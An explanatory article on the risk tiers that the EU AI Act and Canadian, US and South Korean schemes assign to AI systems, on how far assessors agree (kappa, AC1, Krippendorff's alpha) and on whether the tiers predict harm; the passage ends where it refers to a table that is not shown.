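# Reliability and validity of risk tiering schemes for AI systems

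## Risk tiers for AI systems and the two questions asked of them

A risk tier is a category that a law or policy assigns to an AI system to set the duties of those who make or use it. Under most schemes, a spam filter carries no special duties, while whoever makes or uses software that ranks job applicants must test it, document it and monitor its performance. The European Union, South Korea, the Canadian government and the US federal government all use some form of risk tiering. Two questions help to judge whether a scheme works: would different assessors put the same system in the same tier, and do systems in higher tiers go on to cause more harm than systems in lower ones?

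Regulators sort AI systems into tiers because the legal definition of an AI system is very wide. The EU definition covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) traces the EU's tiers to the principle of proportionality, which forbids legislators to impose burdens beyond what their aim requires. The European Commission, which drafted the law, had concluded that regulating every system within the definition would be disproportionate. The tiers may have been modelled on a 2019 proposal by the German Data Ethics Commission for five levels, set by the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 3 of the final law also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act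 by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Legislators first decide which kinds of use belong in which tier, and someone then has to decide which kind a particular product is. In the EU, the provider makes that second decision, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the Canadian and US federal schemes, the government body that wants to use the system makes the assessment. In all three cases, the first assessor also bears the cost of the duties that a high tier would bring, which is a reason to want some outside check on the result. Gil Gasiola notes that a provider that classifies its system too low risks fines, while one that classifies it too high takes on duties the law didn't require of it.

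### The EU AI Act, step by step

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then changed some of its tests and many of its dates. An assessor who has established that a product is an AI system at all starts with Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. On its explainer page, the European Commission's *AI Act*, the Commission counts nine:

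- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places
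- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

The legal text has ten lettered points because it treats intimate images and child abuse material separately. Several entries have exceptions. For instance, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Several also require judgment, such as deciding when manipulation becomes harmful.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, introduced the ban on intimate images and child abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator could therefore leave the prohibited tier because its maker improved the filters, even if its purpose stayed the same.

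If Article 5 does not apply, the assessor turns to Article 6, which offers two routes to high risk. The product route covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a toy or medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only where those laws also require an outside body to assess the product. The legislators rewrote part of this test in 2026, acknowledging in the preamble that the old definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for providers. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assessor therefore has to consider what would happen if the system failed, as well as its purpose. The same amendment moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, so the AI requirements for machines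 will come through machinery law.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system's purpose must match a listed use, not just fall within one of these areas, and the distinctions can be narrow. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives examples from the Commission's draft guidance. Software that grades university students is high-risk, but a language-learning app that grades its users without leading to any accreditation is not. A system that predicts whether a given person will become a crime victim is high-risk, but one that predicts whether crime will occur in a given location is not. A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a system that matches a listed use but poses no significant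 risk.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. For example, providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. The remaining systems have no tier-specific duties, though a few general provisions, such as the one on staff training in AI, still apply to them. General-purpose models, the large models on which many products run, have a separate chapter with its own tests.

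The AI Act's risk tiers are usually drawn as a pyramid with four levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk), which the Commission still publishes. Gil Gasiola argues that the pyramid misdescribes the law, chiefly because "limited risk" is not a level. The transparency duties apply to any system that meets their conditions, including a high-risk one. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk under Annex III and must also disclose that it is a chatbot. The pyramid also omits systems exempted under Article 6(3), whose providers must still document their reasoning and register the system. Gil Gasiola treats these as an extra level between high and minimal.

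Part of this argument depends on Gil Gasiola's own premise that every system must have exactly one level, and the Act explicitly names only the high-risk category. The point about transparency does not need that premise. It also matters for measuring agreement, because an assessor trained on the pyramid may rate the interviewing chatbot "limited" while a colleague rates it "high", each based on a real feature of the system.

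| Part of the Act | What brings a system under it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: prohibited practices | A match with the list of banned practices | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for intimate images and child abuse material |
| Article 50: transparency | Contact with people, synthetic output and some other features, at any risk level | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
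| Article 6(2) and Annex III: high risk | A listed use in one of eight areas | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Article 6(1) and Annex I: high risk | A regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The transparency duties started on time. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission issued guidelines on them on 20 July, less than two weeks before they took effect. The high-risk duties were delayed, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had come out by the time of that update.

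Because of the delay, the EU has no record yet of high-risk classification under binding duties. When the duties start to apply, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Two identical products could then carry different duties because one went on sale a month earlier, which would complicate the record.

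### The Commission's guidelines

The Act required the Commission to explain the high-risk test by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but the draft came out on 19 May. The Commission's web page for the draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), gives the aim as the "uniform application" of Article 6, which is close to what a researcher would call reliability. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. Even a final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

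Most of the draft's general principles concern the intended purpose, which is what the provider says the system is for. The European Commission determines it from the instructions for use, the sales materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation, taken together. The intended purpose does not include misuse, even if it is foreseeable. But if a provider presents a product as good for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes it.

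The European Commission also treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Having a human in the loop does not take a system out of Annex III, though the human's role can affect whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. These two principles probably remove some disagreement between assessors. But assessors still have a good deal to read, and one who sees only the technical file may classify a system differently from one who has also seen the brochure.

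### Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada calculates a system's risk tier from a questionnaire. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete the online Algorithmic Impact Assessment before automating all or part of an administrative decision. Recent versions have 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers carry points. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. This reduction would take a project from 52% of the maximum to about 44%, and so from level III to level II. The change matters because a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Since the scoring rules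 are fixed, two officials can reach different levels for the same project only if they enter different answers.

The US federal government has a single raised tier, "high-impact" AI, which the Office of Management and Budget set out for agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. This memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had separate categories for rights and for safety. A use is high-impact when the system's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must also presume that certain listed purposes are high-impact, though an agency may determine that a particular use is not. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, continue to monitor it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. To apply the "principal basis"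 criterion, an agency must judge how heavily its staff rely on the output, and two officials in the same agency may well judge that differently.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact" and defines it in two parts. The system must be capable of significantly affecting, or endangering, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and its use must fall in a listed area. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loan screening, public services and the evaluation of school pupils. The government can add more by decree. A business must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its assessment. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before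 it would impose fines. The listed areas are broad compared with those in Annex III, and classification depends more on whether the effect is significant.

### A worked example: the staff rota

A tool that schedules shop staff using only hourly customer forecasts and staff availability looks like a low-risk system. It becomes high-risk if it also ranks staff by punctuality and managers' ratings and gives the best shifts to those ranked highest. The European Commission gives almost the same example of this second version, a scheduler for a retail or logistics company. It falls under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, monitors and evaluates workers, or is used for decisions that affect the terms of their work.

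Two careful assessors could disagree about the customer-flow version. Assessor A reads the clause on allocating tasks. The Commission's draft excludes systems from that clause if they rely only on objective, neutral criteria tied to the job, such as availability. Customer flow is not a fact about any worker, so Assessor A concludes that the tool is not high-risk.

Assessor B starts from the clause on the terms of work. The draft lists working-time arrangements and rest periods among those terms, and gives a significant change to regular working hours as an example of a decision affecting them. A manager's formal sign-off on the rota makes no difference if the manager relies heavily on the tool. In a slow month, a tool that follows customer flow will cut somebody's hours or move a regular Tuesday shift to Saturday. Assessor B therefore concludes that the tool is high-risk, even though its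 only information about workers is when they are free.

Assessor A can reply that the draft also sets a threshold of significance and excludes day-to-day decisions, such as when people take lunch within a shift. But a weekly rota falls between the timing of lunch and a significant change to regular hours. Which side of the threshold it falls on may depend on whether the contract promises fixed hours. The provider has to classify the tool before selling it, and will have customers with both kinds of contract.

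The draft treats the availability that workers enter in a scheduling tool as neutral data, but how often they decline offered shifts as behaviour. This distinction is hard to apply because a parent who cannot work on Saturdays could be recorded either way, depending on how the programmer built the screen. If a shop later starts using the tool to rank its staff, contrary to the provider's stated purpose, the shop may take on the provider's obligations.

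### Reliability, legal correctness and predictive validity

The disagreement over the rota tool is a failure of reliability, the degree to which assessors give the same system the same tier. A tier is legally correct if a court or authority would give it under the rules, and the disagreement alone does not show which assessor's tier is correct. A scheme has predictive validity if systems in higher tiers cause more, or more serious, harm than systems in lower tiers. A court's ruling would not show whether rota tools do much harm to the workers they schedule. A scheme can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

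A tiering scheme can be reliable without being valid. If every assessor rated a tool low-risk whenever a manager approved its output, they would agree almost perfectly. But on the Commission's reading of Annex III they would often be wrong, because human involvement does not change whether a use is on the list. If managers approved whatever the tool proposed, the tiers would also fail to separate harmful tools from harmless ones.

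Assessors who always classified systems correctly under the law would also always agree. But a scheme can still reach legally correct tiers when providers' own classifications are unreliable, if an authority reviews each one and corrects the errors. Whether those tiers predict harm depends on where legislators drew the lines between them. Gil Gasiola sees a loophole in the Act, which provides no clear way to move a minimal-risk system to a higher tier if it turns out to pose significant risks in its actual setting. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but if most harm in the meantime came from systems outside the list, a legally correct classification would predict very little.

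Assessors' scores can predict harm even when they don't agree with each other, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the harm a system causes is the sum of two unrelated parts, physical injury and unfair treatment, which vary equally from system to system. One assessor scores only injury and another scores only unfairness, both without error. The correlation between their scores is zero. Yet each set of scores correlates with total harm at 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though neither assessor has applied the legal test. That correlation would be an excellent result for most predictive instruments.

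It is much fairer to judge the high-risk tier as a forecast than to judge the bans in Article 5 that way. Legislators may ban social scoring because they think it wrong, regardless of how many injuries it causes. But the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the European Commission describes the high-risk tier as limited to systems that carry a significant risk of harming people's health and safety, or that negatively affect their fundamental rights. At least the part about risk of harm is a factual claim that evidence could count against.

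### What forensic risk tools have to do with it

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals have sorted people into risk categories for decades to help decide on sentences, release and supervision. They use two main types of tool. An actuarial tool uses a fixed rule to turn listed items into a score and a risk category. With the Static-99R, which is used for men convicted of sexual offences, the evaluator adds up points for ten items, including age at release and the number of earlier offences. In structured professional judgment, the assessor rates listed factors and then chooses low, moderate or high risk without a formula. The best-known example is the HCR-20, which has twenty factors for violence risk. Canada's questionnaire resembles an actuarial tool in form, although its points do not come from follow-up data on harm. The EU's test is closer to structured professional judgment, since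 the assessor works through written criteria and then has to decide.

The research on these tools is useful because forensic psychologists have long asked the same two questions about them. They have had pairs of evaluators rate the same person, in research projects and in ordinary practice, and have followed thousands of people for years to see who reoffended. No AI tiering scheme has comparable evidence. The comparison has limits, though. Forensic evaluators do not usually grade their own product, as AI providers do, although one side in a court case may be paying their fee. They also rate one person with one criminal record, whereas an AI system can run in thousands of workplaces at once and change with the next update. Researchers can look up arrests and convictions, although these records have gaps, but a worker who loses shifts because of a rota tool may never learn that the tool was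 the reason.

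## How agreement between assessors is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between two assessors is the percentage of AI systems they place in the same tier. This percentage is misleading when most systems belong in one tier. If two assessors each call 10 of 100 systems high-risk but choose entirely different ones, they still agree on the 80 systems that neither chose. Their agreement is 80%, even though they never agree that a system is high-risk.

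### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this problem, now known as Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each assessor used the high tier just as often as before, but without regard to what the other did:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

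Suppose two assessors each call 10 of 100 systems high-risk and agree on 5 of those. Each calls 5 systems high-risk that the other does not, and both call the remaining 85 not high-risk, so they agree on 90 systems. By chance, both would call 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of systems high-risk and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% not high-risk. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

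Now suppose each assessor calls 50 of the 100 systems high-risk, and they agree on 45 of those. They still match on 90 systems overall, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

The gap between 0.44 and 0.80 comes from prevalence, the share of systems that the assessors put in the high tier. When nearly everything falls in one tier, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches bring observed agreement close to it, which lowers kappa. In an extreme case from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for geographic data, raters matched on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one of two raters gives every item the same score and the other does not.

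### Is the prevalence effect a flaw?

In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue that doctors should not use kappa to judge how far to trust a diagnosis. A doctor wants to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis for a particular patient, but kappa depends on the mix of patients in the sample. De Vet and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on positive and negative ratings separately. If a high-risk rating counts as positive, positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of systems both assessors rate high-risk, b is the number only the first does, and c is the number only the second does. If each assessor rates 10 of 100 systems high-risk and they have 5 of those systems in common, agreement is 50% on the high-risk tier and 94% on the lower tier.

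Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that kappa should fall as prevalence moves further from 50%. Agreement on 80% of cases may be a decent result when both raters call half the cases positive, but it is the lowest agreement possible when both call 90% positive. Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), similarly defend kappa because high reliability is hard to reach with any measure in a very homogeneous population.

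Kappa can be lower when few systems are high-risk, even if the assessors are just as careful. Suppose two assessors using a two-tier scheme each get the tier right 90% of the time, whatever the true tier, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of systems in any collection, but kappa is 0.64 if half the systems are truly high-risk and 0.39 if a tenth are. The high-risk label is also less reliable in the second collection. When one assessor calls a system high-risk there, the other agrees only 50% of the time, compared with 82% in the balanced collection.

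This loss is a real problem for a scheme whose high tier is meant to be exceptional, and kappa should reflect it. A kappa from a test set in which half the systems are high-risk is therefore weak evidence of how well assessors would agree on an ordinary mix of products.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that assessors flip a coin on some cases and are certain about the rest, so only the coin flips produce agreement by chance. He estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of high-risk ratings. This estimate is largest when the assessors use both tiers equally, so for a given percentage of matches, AC1 rises and kappa falls as ratings concentrate in one tier.

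| High-risk calls by each assessor, out of 100 | Shared high-risk calls | Matching tiers | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the high tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |

The top row shows why AC1 is a poor replacement for kappa here. Two assessors who never rate the same system high-risk get an AC1 of 0.76, and two who each rate 10 systems high-risk at random would get about 0.78.

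The choice of coefficient can reverse a finding. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that looked for limits on borrowing in company filings. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa and lowered AC1 for all six pairs of systems. The changes were small, at most 0.016, but a regulator testing new guidance could use the same ratings to report either better or worse agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, therefore advise researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance and to report the raw agreement, the prevalence of each category and at least one alternative coefficient.

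### Many assessors, missing ratings and ordered tiers

Cohen's kappa is for two assessors who both rate every system. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of assessors and with gaps in the data. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement comes from comparing the ratings that different assessors gave to the same system, and the expected disagreement comes from pairing ratings at random from the whole pool. Alpha can still be calculated if an assessor skips a system, but a system with only one rating is excluded because there is no other rating to compare it with. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers rate 12 items, 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing, and alpha is 0.74.

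Pooling the ratings also makes a difference when one assessor is stricter than another. Suppose an authority rates 30 of 100 systems high-risk, and a provider rates only 10 of those 30 high-risk and no others. Kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each assessor's own rate of high-risk ratings, so the difference in strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa partly for this reason, since a systematic difference between assessors is a failure of reliability.

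When tiers are ordered, a disagreement between levels I and II is less serious than one between levels I and IV. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. Under the common quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) applies to a weighted version of AC1, the credit is 1 minus the square of the distance between the two ratings, with distance measured as a fraction of the whole scale. On Canada's four levels, ratings one level apart would get 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89, ratings two levels apart 0.56, and ratings at opposite ends 0. Alpha can also account for order. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha rose from 0.48 to 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the points into account, because most disagreements were one step apart.

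Weighted kappa gives partial credit when assessors choose nearby tiers, which makes sense only if the distances between tiers are meaningful. The EU's categories are not cleanly ordered, so using weighted kappa on the four-level pyramid would assume distances the law does not define. Canada's levels are ordered, but equal spacing gives a disagreement between levels II and III the same credit as one between I and II, even though the step from II to III adds a requirement that a human make the final decision. Researchers can choose other weights. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, tried several sets on diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, including one that treated "certain" and "probable" as the same answer.

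*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York text, explains that kappa also tends to rise when a researcher combines neighbouring categories on an ordered scale. A study in which assessors judge only whether systems are high-risk may therefore report better agreement than one that keeps every risk level, even if the assessors are equally good.

### Scores and cut-offs

For tools that produce a score, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. In its basic form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems:

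intraclass correlation = variance between systems / (variance between systems + error variance)

De Vet and colleagues explain the idea with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters among adults, who range from about 50 kg to more than 100 kg, but it matters a lot among newborn babies. Similarly, assessors who make errors of the same size will get a lower coefficient on a set of similar AI systems than on a varied set. Kappa is closely related to the intraclass correlation, and its dependence on prevalence is the same effect in categorical ratings.

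Assessors can assign different tiers even when their scores have a high intraclass correlation, because a small difference in scores can cross a cut-off. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, scores of 50% and 51% fall in different levels, while scores of 26% and 50% fall in the same one. The discount for mitigation adds another threshold, so two officials can place a project just above a cut-off in different levels if one credits it with 79% of the mitigation points and the other with 80%.

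How often two assessors place a project in different tiers depends on how many projects score near a cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve centred on a cut-off, and the intraclass correlation is 0.90, two assessors will put about one project in seven on opposite sides of it. A scheme could reassess only the projects close to a cut-off, which would take less work than reassessing all of them. The threshold for a "significant" change to working hours in the EU's test divides a continuous quantity in much the same way, although the test has no points.

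### What counts as good agreement

The most familiar verbal labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to discuss a single example, in which two neurologists classified patients from Winnipeg and New Orleans by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

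Krippendorff's benchmarks are stricter than Landis and Koch's. The textbook *Content Analysis* recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Krippendorff wrote it for researchers who draw conclusions from texts that trained readers have sorted into categories. A coefficient of 0.65, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial", would be too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's benchmarks. Psychiatric researchers have also disagreed about whether a kappa of 0.3 is acceptable or poor for a diagnosis.

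The labels also do not carry over from one coefficient to another. In the example with 10 high-risk calls each and 5 shared, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate", while the AC1 of 0.88 would be "almost perfect" for the same ratings. Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop using the labels for AC1. The coefficients are also subject to sampling error. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff put the 95% confidence interval for alpha at 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70, but a 95% chance that it was below 0.80.

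None of these benchmarks reflects the consequences of assigning the wrong legal tier. A tier that is too low deprives people of the testing and oversight intended for them under the law, while one that is too high makes a provider pay for unnecessary work and may keep a useful product off the market. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, another University of York text, makes the general point that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

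Suppose again that two assessors each rate 10 of 100 systems high-risk and agree on 5 of them, so 15 systems have at least one high-risk rating. If a court would put all 15 in the high tier, each assessor has missed 5 systems. If it would put only the 5 shared ones there, each has burdened 5 providers unnecessarily. Kappa is 0.44 in both cases, but if a wrongly low tier does ten times as much damage as a wrongly high one, each assessor's mistakes do ten times as much damage in the first case.

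If wrongly putting a system in the low tier is ten times as bad as wrongly putting it in the high tier, a system should go in the high tier whenever the probability that it belongs there exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A fairly low kappa could then be acceptable if the scheme treated a system as high-risk whenever either assessor did. If the two errors were closer to equally bad, that rule would be hard to justify, and better agreement would matter more. Agreement also matters for fairness, since two firms selling the same product should not have different duties because different people assessed them.

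No statistic based on the ratings alone can show whether the tiers are legally correct. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* fitted a model that estimates the right answers from the pattern of agreement. When all four AI systems found no limit in a filing, the model's estimated probability that there was one was below 1 in 10,000. But the outputs would have been the same if all four systems had missed a limit. Detecting a shared mistake like this requires an outside standard, such as a ruling or a careful legal review.

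### Why assessors disagree

A low coefficient shows that assessors disagree, but the remedy depends on the cause. The two assessors of the rota tool had the same facts but read the rules differently, and clearer rules can help with that. Menzner and Leidner recommend instructions that describe each category with examples and counterexamples, and say that the instructions usually need several rounds of trial and revision. They also warn that some cases really are ambiguous. For those, a binding ruling or a default tier may work better than more guidance.

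Assessors may also disagree because they lack facts about the system. If neither knows whether a shop's contracts promise fixed hours, both have to guess, and they may guess differently even if the rule is clear. The provider then needs to supply better documentation, since rewriting the rule would achieve little.

A provider's interest in a low tier is harder to deal with, though outside review, random checks and fines can counter it. The problem can also be hidden when assessors share that interest, because they may agree with each other. For example, two rival makers of rota tools might agree perfectly that rota tools are low-risk because both want a low tier. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that choosing assessors with a stake in the result, or letting them discuss how to read the instructions, produces deceptively high agreement.

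Researchers can separate the causes of disagreement by varying one thing at a time. If assessors with no stake in the outcome all receive the same complete file, any remaining disagreement comes mostly from the rules, or from differences in skill and attention. Removing documents from the file would show how much missing facts matter. Comparing the tiers providers assign themselves with those disinterested assessors assign from the same file would show whether providers tend to choose lower tiers. Even a consistent tendency would not prove self-interest, because some assessors are stricter than others. Of the 149 Winnipeg patients in Landis and Koch's example, the Winnipeg neurologist called 84 certain cases of multiple sclerosis and the New Orleans neurologist called only 44, though presumably neither had anything to gain.

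## What a tier can predict when harm is rare

Even if assessors always agreed on a system's tier, harm might be no more common in the high tier than outside it. Legal scholars disagree about whether that would be a fault, because they disagree about whether a tier is a prediction.

### A legal judgment or a forecast

On one view, a tier records a decision about which rights and interests deserve protection. Mahler (2025), in *Risk Narrative*, argues that the EU's tiers serve to keep the burden of the law proportionate, and that the language of risk is largely a way of presenting them. Legislators could describe traffic law in the same terms without changing its rules. Military tanks would be an "unacceptable risk" on civilian roads, cars would be "high-risk" vehicles that need registration and safety checks, and bicycles would be minimal-risk. The EU's machinery law lists machines that need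 stricter checks without using the words "high-risk".

Safety engineers can use earlier accidents to estimate the chance that a surgical robot will injure someone. Mahler points out that lawyers seldom reason about rights this way, because they argue over whether an interference is justified rather than how probable it is. If the police scan every face in a public square, they have already interfered with people's privacy, even if no one comes to further harm. A low incident count would therefore not answer an objection based on privacy.

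Mahler also cites the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who regards the categories as political compromises that lack criteria outsiders could review. Parts of Article 5 fit that description. In the same volume, García Majado notes that legislators justified the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools by citing the technology's limited reliability and the power imbalance in those settings. Both reasons also apply to migration control and policing, but the European Parliament tried and failed to extend the ban to those areas. Even a perfect forecast would leave some choices open. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* describes risk regulation as itself a normative choice, because this approach assumes that people will develop and use AI systems.

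The opposing view also starts from proportionality. The Commission concluded that regulating every AI system would be disproportionate. If so, a high tier whose systems are no riskier than others would burden their providers needlessly. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) add in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that several provisions of the Act depend on comparing risks. The Commission may add a use to Annex III only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and a provider may claim the Article 6(3) exemption only for a system that poses no significant risk.

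In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) interprets the tiers using the safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, the bans cover intolerable risks, and the high-risk tier covers risks that are tolerable once the provider has reduced them as far as is reasonable. Risks outside these two tiers are broadly acceptable. Sorting uses this way requires a judgment of how dangerous each one is, and that judgment could be wrong.

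The two views conflict less than they seem to. Legislators decide what counts as harm and how much it matters, and incident counts cannot refute those decisions. But once they have decided that unlawful discrimination in hiring is a harm, the number of hiring tools that discriminate is a matter of fact. Mahler adopts a definition of risk-based regulation in which duties vary with the "perceived riskiness" of an activity, and that perception can be mistaken. If a use violates a right every time, as with the scanned faces, there is nothing to forecast. Most uses in Annex III are different, since some hiring or credit-scoring systems will do serious harm and others won't.

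### A law without a method for calculating risk

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but the EU has not explained how to calculate it. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) had already criticised the Act for lacking a clear way to assess risks in concrete situations. They proposed building realistic risk scenarios, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numeric threshold for acceptable levels of bias or intrusion on privacy.

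Part of the difficulty is measuring severity. The Commission's impact assessment concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts sometimes assign these effects a monetary value. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay a person €400 after their personal data was unlawfully transferred to a third country. Where a monetary value makes no sense, as with freedom of expression, an assessor could still rank harms by severity.

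Probability is no easier to assess, because it depends on what counts as the event. If a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in a million and holds a million conversations a year, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 63%. Both figures describe the same product, but a provider who wants a low tier will prefer the one-in-a-million figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". A provider could also treat the observed frequency of harm as its probability and collect so little data that the estimate is zero.

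"High risk" implies no particular rate of harm unless the scheme gives a method for deriving one. Without that rate, researchers cannot check the tier's calibration, which is whether the implied rate matches the observed one. They can still check whether harm is more common in the high tier than outside it, but they must first decide which event to count, over what period, and how serious it must be.

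### The base-rate problem

Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights*, warn that a scheme which fixes its risk categories in advance may include too many applications in a category or too few. Two statistics describe these errors for a high tier. Sensitivity is the share of harmful systems that the tier catches, and specificity is the share of harmless systems that it leaves out. A third statistic, the positive predictive value, is the share of systems in the tier that turn out to be harmful. It depends on the other two and on the base rate, the share of all systems that cause harm:

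positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Nobody knows the real figures, so this example uses invented ones. Of 10,000 AI systems, 100 cause serious harm in a year. The high tier includes 70 of those 100, a sensitivity of 70%. It also includes 1,485 of the 9,900 harmless systems, or 15%, so its specificity is 85%. In total, 4.5% of the 1,555 systems in the high tier cause harm, compared with 0.36% (30) of the 8,445 systems outside it.

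Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The high tier in the example would fail this standard. It is right about 8,485 systems, the 70 harmful ones it catches and the 8,415 harmless ones it leaves out, while calling every system harmless would be right about 9,900. Meehl and Rosen also complained that their colleagues virtually never reported base rates, which made most published tests difficult or impossible to evaluate.

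With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tier would pass only if more than 17.6% of all systems caused harm. To pass at a base rate of 1%, it would have to include fewer than 70 harmless systems instead of 1,485. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

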